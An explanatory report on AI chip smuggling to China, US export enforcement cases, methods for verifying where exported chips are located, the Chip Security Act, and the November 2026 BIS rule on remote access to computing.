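Super Micro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer hardware to Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*. Servers and components went from the United States to Iran through the United Arab Emirates, so the use of a third country is much older than the controls on AI chips. The conviction is a good reason to ask about the company's internal controls, but it is not evidence against Liaw.

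Other cases start with buyers inside the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice charged four US residents with conspiring to export Nvidia GPUs to China (U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). In March 2026 it charged three people who had allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them through Thailand (U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). Singapore has charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A fraud conviction would not by itself prove that the chips reached China.

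### How many chips are smuggled?

Court cases give a minimum for the amount of smuggling, since they cover only what investigators found. Journalists have found more. According to Transformer, a Financial Times investigation put the value of Nvidia chips that secretly reached China in three months at $1 billion.

Epoch AI estimates the total at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Customs records offer rough support for the median.

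CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts who believe that more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022, but it doesn't explain how they arrived at that number. The figure counts chips, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents. It may also include downgraded chips, such as the H20, that Nvidia sold legally in China.

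In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There’s no evidence of any AI chip diversion." By October 2026, according to Infobae, the company was instead saying that authorities and the media had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the capacity China already has.

The later claim is easier to defend because it covers only what people have found. If a B200 counts as a little over two H100s, the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case equals about 1.5% of the 1.1 million H100-equivalents attributed to Chinese companies. All of Company-1's purchases would equal about 7%. But the amount found is weak evidence of the total diverted. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for diversion is about a quarter of what Chinese companies are recorded as owning, and the median is 60%. If those estimates are anywhere near right, diversion is not negligible.

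### What the enforcement agency can do

BIS relies heavily on exporters to stop bad sales, and expects them to check for red flags before shipping, meaning signs that a buyer may not be the real user, and to investigate any they find. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed letter", which tells it that particular sales need a licence. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS sent one in 2020 to the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials about sales to the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC.

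After delivery, officials can carry out an end-use check, a physical inspection of the exported goods, but they may have to wait for the host government to arrange it. Axelrod (2023), then BIS's head of export enforcement, told Congress about a policy for such delays. If the host government does not enable a check within 60 days, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List, which is a stronger penalty. A buyer could therefore have about four months before facing that penalty. By comparison, prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that $510 million of servers went to China in about three weeks.

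A company on the Unverified List can't receive goods under certain licence exceptions, and its suppliers must keep more records, as Kurland (2024) told a Senate committee. Megaspeed's Entity List entry requires a licence for every item subject to US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. A committee of several departments makes these decisions and doesn't need proof of a crime. This lets BIS act earlier than a prosecutor could, but listing a company doesn't recover the chips it already has, and smugglers can set up a new shell company.

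Conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, and companies can also face large civil penalties. The German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay BIS $36.2 million over sensors supplied to Huawei, even though it had reported the violations itself. Applied Materials received a record penalty over its sales to SMIC. Neither case involved AI chips. As of November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

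Staff shortages limit all of this. In a 2024 speech, BIS acknowledged that it lacked the resources to monitor every export or investigate every possible violation, so opening one investigation meant not opening another. CSIS still considers the agency under-resourced for the scale of the problem and recommends hiring more investigators and posting attachés in countries where smugglers reroute chips. That seems sensible, because the Super Micro case suggests that inspectors need the time and technical skill to test the machines. Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are.

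### Signs that should prompt an inquiry

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, but an exporter or official who sees one should ask more questions before the next shipment.

- A new company places enormous orders. Megaspeed was only about a year old when it committed to buying $2 billion worth of GPUs.
- Expensive servers sit in a warehouse. AI chips lose value quickly and earn nothing in storage, yet Company-1 supposedly kept its purchases there. Running 36,000 B200s, at about 1,000 watts per chip plus the usual overheads, would take about 75 MW of IT power. A genuine buyer on that scale should be able to name the data centre.
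- A seller depends heavily on one little-known customer. Company-1 accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Revenue like that gives sales staff a strong reason not to ask questions.
- The buyer's own customer pays in advance and takes a claim on the hardware. Apex reportedly paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance. A person familiar with the deals told CNA that such payments are common in the industry, so the right response is to ask who will use the chips and where.
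- Names or owners lead back to China. BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias of two Megaspeed companies. Megaspeed also bought hardware from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Nvidia says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.
- A related company keeps buying after a supplier has cut off the group, as Speedmatrix reportedly did.
- One supplier keeps selling to a restricted customer after its competitors have stopped. According to Axelrod, the hard-drive maker Seagate sold millions of drives to Huawei after its only two rivals had ended their sales.
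- Someone has removed the original packaging or moved the serial numbers. Both allegedly happened in the Super Micro case, and inspectors who see either should ask to have the servers switched on.

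## Checking that exported chips are where they were sent

An inspector who watches a server start up confirms that a real chip is in that building on that day. Export officials want to confirm this for thousands of chips in many countries, for years after delivery. They can ask the owner, send an inspector, time how quickly a chip responds to a signal, or test whether it behaves like the chip that left the factory.

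In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare checks that the United States could have working within about a year. The table gives their effectiveness ratings. They did not rate fingerprinting, which is further from practical use.

| Method | How it works | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | An auditor traces a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low | Forged papers |
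| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers with a list | High | Cost, and replicas |
| Fixed cameras | An auditor watches the racks remotely | Medium | Faked video |
| Video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor directs | Medium | Faked video |
| Random return | The owner sends a chosen chip to a US office at short notice | High | Needs a registry and trained staff |
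| Delay-based check | A server times the chip's reply | High | Offline chips cannot reply |
| Physical fingerprint | A server compares the chip's behaviour with a factory record | Not rated | Tested on 24 chips |

They think someone could evade any one of these checks, so they recommend combining them. Delay-based checks would run all the time, video would provide periodic confirmation, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites and those where something looked wrong.

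### Declarations and shipping records

Most checks depend on a record of where each chip should be. BIS has part of this record, because exporters state quantities and end users in licence applications and export filings. Those figures show what a company has received, but not what it still has. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require owners to keep inventory logs. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" are an exception, and must report twice a year.

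The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed a wider duty, under which companies would notify BIS whenever they exported or re-exported a controlled AI chip or transferred its ownership (CNAS 2025). This would help with the part of the market that officials know least about. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for a later resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips, though they aren't allowed to deliberately avoid finding out. A foreign reseller is liable under US law, but checking its records may be impractical without its government's cooperation.

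Smugglers can also forge documents or hide behind other companies, so Avellar and Grunewald expect checks on paperwork to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication. A declaration is still useful because it commits the owner to a claim that others can check. For example, a company that has declared 500 chips at an address in Johor must be able to show them when an inspector arrives.

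### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for inspections. The operator first sends the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list, photograph them and file a report. They should also check the identities of the people they meet, since one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Attestation, in which a switched-on chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, is the most reliable way to expose a replica chip.

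Inspectors don't have to test every chip. If they choose a sample at random from a large site, then

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

where n is the number of chips in the sample. If 10% of the chips are gone, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are gone, inspectors need about 300 for a 95% chance. These numbers are almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000. The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, however, because an operator who knew the choice in advance could make sure that those chips were present.

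Visits take staff and money that BIS lacks. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald say this would not fully close the gap even if Congress provided it. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

Video is a cheaper way to check that chips are where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and a chip inspectorate could monitor server racks the same way. The main danger is synthetic video of a compliant facility. To make faking harder, each camera could carry a cryptographic certificate and stand in view of another camera. In a live walkthrough, the auditor could ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Even genuine video only covers places that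 have cameras. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the agency's early focus on checking declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

A random return request would check chips without inspectors having to travel. BIS would pick a serial number from a registry, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and send it back. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more should not disrupt them much. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a cluster of 36,000 chips would need about 160 replacements a year, and 30 return requests would increase the number of chips removed by less than a fifth.

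The burden could be greater for Nvidia's newer racks, because several chips share a board and the owner might have to send the whole board. The deadline is also weaker assurance than it seems, since a courier can fly a parcel from southern China to Singapore within 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald propose that owners use an established shipping company, which makes it harder to send a chip secretly from somewhere else.

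### Timing a chip's reply

The delay-based check would let a verifier test many chips often without visiting them. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out the idea in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The check relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations.

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before and starts a clock.
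2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A correct one shows that the answer came from that chip's key, and the fresh number shows that nobody recorded the answer earlier.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. An official compares the result with the chip's registered address. Other landmark servers can repeat the test.

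The conversion in step 4 is simple:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a chip registered in Johor answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds. Because the signal travels out and back, the chip can be no more than 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 2,600 × 2 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds.

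Some links, such as radio, are faster than fibre, so a cautious official would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which nothing can exceed. At that speed, the 5-millisecond reply puts the chip within 750 km, which still excludes Shenzhen.

| Place | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply in fibre | Fastest possible reply at the speed of light in a vacuum |
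|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14 ms | 10 ms |
| Sanya, on China's Hainan island | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

As the table shows, officials need to base the cut-off on the nearest place in China that could house the chips, rather than on Shenzhen. A reply in 22 milliseconds over fibre would rule out Shenzhen but not Sanya.

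### Why the delay check can't pinpoint a chip

A reply can be slow because the chip needs time to sign the number, data waits in queues, or cables follow an indirect route. But no signal can arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow reply is weak evidence that it is far away. A chip that took 30 milliseconds to answer might be in Shenzhen, or it might be in Johor on a poor connection.

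The forum post *AI Compute Governance* shows how large these delays can be. It compares reply times from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, measured from the Fraser Valley in British Columbia. Amazon's replies were several times faster. Microsoft's took long enough, by the post's calculation, for a signal to cross the Pacific. That calculation counts the outward and return journeys together, so the server could be at most half as far away as the post calculates, but the reply time still does little to narrow down its location.

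Using several landmark servers narrows the area. Each reply defines a circle around one server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *The Chip Security Act*, an article by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the method, describes a chip exchanging signals with a dozen or more widely spread servers. The overlap may still include several cities. A 500 km circle around Singapore includes both Johor and Kuala Lumpur, so a single reply could not show that an owner had moved chips from one to the other. For export controls this often doesn't matter, because the main question is whether the chips have gone to China. IAPS acknowledges that the method is much less precise than GPS, but considers it precise enough for enforcement and harder to fake.

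Better timing would not fix some of the method's weaknesses. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so if someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. An attacker who controlled a landmark server could falsify its measurements. Some regions also have no suitable servers nearby. The Chinese border is only about 150 km from Hanoi, so confirming that a chip in Hanoi is not in China would require a server very close to the chip and a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds.

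Offline chips are probably the biggest obstacle to catching smugglers. A chip can respond only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the method can't track it in a truck or a warehouse. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in the Super Micro case might never have responded to a landmark server.

Officials could treat a chip that doesn't report as having failed the check. An owner might have 90 days after delivery to connect each chip or explain the delay, since installation often takes weeks or months. That deadline would have come too late to prevent the diversion of the first servers, since one alleged diversion took about three weeks. But the buyer in that case placed orders over two years, so Super Micro could have refused the later orders if the earliest servers had failed to report. Avellar and Grunewald's "High" rating for delay-based checks seems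 justified only if the checks are paired with such a rule.

### Recognising a chip by its fingerprint

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) note that Nvidia's security system for protecting a chip's keys was not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. A verifier worried about stolen keys could instead identify a chip by something harder to copy. Tee and Happel use the small differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model.

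The method is a program that makes a GPU's many processing units race one another. Each unit reads a shared counter, increases it by one, and records the number it read. These numbers show the order in which the units reached the counter. After many rounds, the combined results form a fingerprint that differs from one GPU to another. The program also takes a starting number, or seed, that determines which units race and how long each one waits, so a different seed produces a different fingerprint.

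Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program on it with many seeds and store the results. Later, a landmark server would send the chip one unused seed, time its answer and compare that answer with the stored result. An owner couldn't reuse an old answer because the seed would be new.

Tee and Happel ran their test on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented from a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory record and used the other two as tests. A single test run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

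The result is promising, but picking one GPU out of 24 is much easier than telling apart the millions in use. A real check would be easier in one way, because the server would compare the fingerprint with one chip's record instead of searching them all, but it would still need to reject millions of similar chips. Tee and Happel have also not established whether a fingerprint stays the same after the chip has travelled, restarted or warmed up, or whether an attacker could simulate it.

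Timing is also a problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and the minimum round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen is 26 milliseconds, less than 1% of that. If the running time varied by 1%, or if someone made the program 1% faster, the delay might no longer rule out Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent and hard to shorten, but they do not report how much it varied. Until someone solves this problem, fingerprints are probably better suited to on-site inspections, where they could confirm that a chip is the one that left the factory even if someone has copied its key.

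### What the methods cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that delay-based checks would cost less than $1 million for developing the firmware (the basic software built into the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. They expect chipmakers to provide both. At the earlier estimate of $69,000 per B200 with its surrounding equipment, $12.5 million would buy about 180 chips. The cost figures for the checks come from Brass and Aarne's original proposal, so they are not independent. They also exclude the registry and the staff who would investigate failed checks.

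The *Export Controls* page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which found that delay-based checks and physical inspections were the two best methods. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET researchers found delay-based checks more cost-effective. CSET recommends using these checks widely and adding a small number of inspections.

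This conclusion is plausible because checking another connected chip costs almost nothing once the servers are in place, while every visit takes staff time and travel. Inspectors may still be needed alongside delay-based checks, because some data centres are deliberately cut off from outside networks and may have to be checked in person.

### Nvidia's own monitoring tool

Nvidia has built a tool that could help check where exported chips are. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an early version as an optional software update that would estimate a chip's position from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs.

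Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A program on the customer's servers reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Anyone can inspect the program's code. Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It provides cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so its evidence is weaker for the large number of Hopper chips already in use.

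Nvidia has gradually made the tool less voluntary. In November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to sign up for it to become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to install the software. It also promised to inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery.

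TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia had not specified any penalties for companies that refuse. TecnoAndroid found that the announcement gave no start date and did not explain how Nvidia would verify locations during government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If the total were only slightly higher and all were B200s, they would amount to about 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

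The requirement also applies to companies that openly run data centres. A shell company that buys servers to ship them elsewhere has no reason to install monitoring software. Nvidia could catch such a buyer only by comparing its own sales with the chips that later appear in the monitoring system and following up on the missing ones.

The Megaspeed case shows why regular checks are better than a single count, which goes out of date when chips are moved. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November that the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. Tom's Hardware also reported that the landlord of a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia had ended its contract in April and given 68.4 MW of capacity to another customer. If that figure is IT power, the space could have held about 47,000 H100s.

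### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, a House bill from Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check where advanced AI chips are after export.

The bill leaves the choice of method fairly open. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, chipmakers could use software, firmware or hardware, and possibly on-site inspections. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that companies would have to prove where their chips were, but the government would not track the chips directly. The group also says that periodic audits could be used for data centres with no outside connection.

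The text quoted by Avellar and Grunewald calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, which favours methods that already work. Fingerprinting would probably not qualify, because the published test covered only 24 chips.

The bill would also require companies to tell the Commerce Department when an exported chip changed location or turned up somewhere other than the place named in its licence application, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that manufacturers would have to share credible information about possible diversion. The Commerce Department would study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

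The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the chip bill and two related measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

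On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include all three measures in the final defence package. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that he was the last lawmaker who had to approve them and that the bills had changed little. She described the requirement as covering "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which could include a tool like Nvidia's. As of 4 December, both chambers still had to pass the package. Congressional leaders had not released the final text, so chipmakers did not yet know their deadlines.

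### Industry's objections

The chip industry doubts that the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", and Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes the phrase approvingly. Transformer reported that the association and other industry groups also asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

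Supporters reply that the chips already have most of what location verification requires. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, because its chips already contain the necessary communication hardware. Developers have also built a basic version for the H100. The CAIS Action Fund says Nvidia accepts that it can provide location verification through software. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds also makes it hard for the company to argue that monitoring is infeasible.

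A prototype and a tool for cooperative customers don't show how well location checks would resist a well-funded smuggler, so it is still partly fair to call them "untested". AI Frontiers argues that even an imperfect check would give BIS an early warning and raise smugglers' risk of getting caught. That is a good reason to use location checks, provided officials treat a passed check as evidence, not proof. A public trial in which independent experts tried to defeat the system would answer much of the industry's objection.

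Nvidia has also warned that hackers could exploit a hidden way into a chip or a switch for disabling it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (August 2025). The warning is reasonable, but a delay-based check needs neither feature. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Officials who learned that a chip was in China therefore could not rely on the Act to have it shut down, but they could investigate the seller and stop further shipments.

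Removing kill switches from the bill may not reassure foreign customers. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Transformer reports that Nvidia worries that it could lose overseas business even if these fears are unfounded. Opening the code, allowing outside security reviews, and limiting the data to a signed reply and its timing could help.

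The Townhall article, by a former congressman, compares the three chip bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The comparison is a useful warning about driving customers away, but it fits a licensing requirement better than a location check, which lets the sale go ahead. The article also says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. US rules already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so those sales are weak evidence of whether a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf would choose Huawei to avoid a location check.

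The bill's flexibility could be a more serious weakness than any of these. "Periodic" audits can be announced in advance, and a company that knows when auditors are coming has time to set up replicas like those in the Super Micro case. The Commerce Department's regulations could make this much harder by requiring short-notice visits at which inspectors choose the chips and have each one perform attestation.

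## Applying US export rules to a foreign data centre

Since 19 November 2026, an operator can break US export rules by renting a chip to a prohibited customer, even if the chip never moves. A location check showing that the chip is still in Johor would not detect this. The change comes from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the agency had considered public comments. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

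### Four questions to answer in order

The rules apply to the company that ships a chip out of the United States and to anyone who later re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a country. A data centre operator can count as making such a transfer even if it had no part in the original sale. All of these companies face the same four questions.

| Question | What to establish | When a licence is needed |
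|---|---|---|
| Is the chip covered? | Its TPP, performance density and classification | If it isn't covered, these rules don't apply |
| Does the destination need a licence? | The country of delivery | For most buyers in a listed country |
| Where are the buyer and its ultimate parent headquartered? | Ownership all the way up | Even for one chip, if the answer is Macau or a D:5 country |
| Who will use the capacity? | The operator's customers, and their customers | If companies from Macau or D:5 countries get more than 12 million TPP |

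A company has to answer the last two questions even when its answer to the second poses no problem. For example, a German-owned data centre in Germany can buy H100s without a US licence unless it will rent too many of them to a Chinese firm.

The US control list puts advanced AI chips under code 3A090 and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule covers both codes, along with related entries, software and technology, but excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own entry within 3A090. The chips remain controlled when they are built into a foreign-made server. US rules often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but a re-exporter can't use that allowance if it knows of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

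The third question usually decides a direct sale. BIS presumes it will refuse a licence for a D:5 country or a company headquartered in one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The main exception is for some less powerful chips bound for China or Macau. Katten lists 24 countries in Group D:5, while National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) counts 22, so an exporter should check the regulation itself.

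### How the rules reached this point

In October 2022 BIS placed controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and items for supercomputers, aimed mainly at China. It tightened them a year later to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. The 2023 rules also required a licence for chips going to a third country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or Macau. The rules did not expressly address whether renting out a chip's capacity to such a company counted. Chinese demand then moved abroad. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of American AI chips.

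BIS then issued the Diffusion Rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the rule's country quotas would cover mainstream computing products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA, 2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It then imposed many of the same security and customer-screening conditions case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). In January 2026 BIS introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. Among other conditions, BIS (2026) requires that the recipient have adequate security, that the chips be independently tested in the United States, and that production for China not take factory capacity away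 from American customers. The November rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights.

### The limit on renting

The new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations requires a licence when a company supplies covered chips and knows that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. In this section, a restricted company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews each application case by case. The official text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where other documents use AI, because an executive order changed the term.

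The rule gives the limit only in TPP. National Law Review worked out approximate hardware equivalents:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At the earlier figure of 1.45 kilowatts of IT power per H100, 758 H100s draw about 1.1 MW. Satellite searches become reliable only at around 10 MW, and BIS guidance of May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above that size. To enforce the new limit, officials therefore have to rely on what operators and suppliers know about their customers, rather than on looking for buildings.

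Linked data centres count together, even if the link is digital. Cloud companies routinely connect their sites to balance workloads, so a company with many Chinese customers may have to add up the capacity it supplies to them in several countries. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping capacity for restricted companies separate from the rest.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule doesn't resolve whether an operator must add up the computing capacity it provides to unrelated restricted companies. The answer could matter more than where the threshold is set. A cloud company renting eight H100s to each of 100 small Chinese firms would be over the limit if the customers count together, but otherwise could serve all of them without a licence under section 744.24.

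### Customers behind the customer

The company that signs the rental contract may not be the one that matters. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule also covers a data centre that rents to an unrestricted company which then does one of the following:

- trains models for a restricted company
- takes part in training them
- provides models to a restricted company.

The last category could be very broad. Suppose a French developer runs its chatbot on a rented cluster in Norway and sells access to a manufacturer in China. The developer is providing a model to a restricted company, although most of the cluster serves other people. The operator in Norway would have to find out about the Chinese customer and decide how much of the cluster's capacity to attribute to that customer.

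Suppliers can't avoid these questions by not asking, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). BIS expects a supplier to collect the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to produce them. The checks must show whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use and must resolve the doubt before shipping.

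The Megaspeed records show where such checks might have helped. Megaspeed's customer Apex is a Singapore company whose parent is Alibaba. If the rule had been in force and Megaspeed had answered honestly about its customers, a supplier would have learned that it probably needed a licence. A refusal to answer would have triggered the presumption. A convincing lie would have been harder to catch, because the supplier usually sees only the records that the data centre chooses to share.

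An operator has to keep checking how its chips are used after they arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same operator. The operator then needs its own licence. A supplier that ships covered chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing.

### The exemption for recommender systems

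The licence requirement does not apply to computing for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that picks videos for social media users or products for shoppers. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers tools that are "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify.

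To use the exemption, the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks the supplier has made. Katten notes that under the rule's introduction, operators serving recommender systems may continue without a licence for only 90 days, but the regulation itself contains no such limit. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

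The exemption could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose business includes recommending videos on TikTok. The same Nvidia chips can run a recommender and later train a language model, and an operator that only supplies machines and network access may not be able to tell which they are doing. The word "exclusively" makes the legal test strict without giving the operator a way to check whether a customer meets it.

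### Customers who were there before the rule

The rule also applies to existing rentals. A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied. An operator that applied in mid-December would leave BIS about two months to decide.

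The deadline is harder to interpret because the rule doesn't define "significant volume", although BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP. According to WilmerHale, the rule also doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. This omission matters because a data centre that keeps serving an existing customer has not exported anything or changed how it uses its chips. The threat of future restrictions may be more effective than the legal wording, since an operator that can't buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

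Chips already in transit when the rule appeared have a separate grace period. They can travel under the old rules if the shipment is completed within 30 days.

### Five new licence countries and the UAE

The five-country requirement comes from the same rule but applies independently of the limit on renting. Covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS considers the effect on US security, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

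Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each transaction. The reports are due on the first business day of the following month and list the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). Over time, they should give BIS a fairly detailed record of American-owned capacity in the five countries, although they would cover only deliveries, not what happens to the chips afterwards.

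The exemption applies only to the destination requirement. An American cloud company can receive chips in Johor without a licence, but it still needs one to rent chips totalling more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, because section 744.24 has no exception for American operators.

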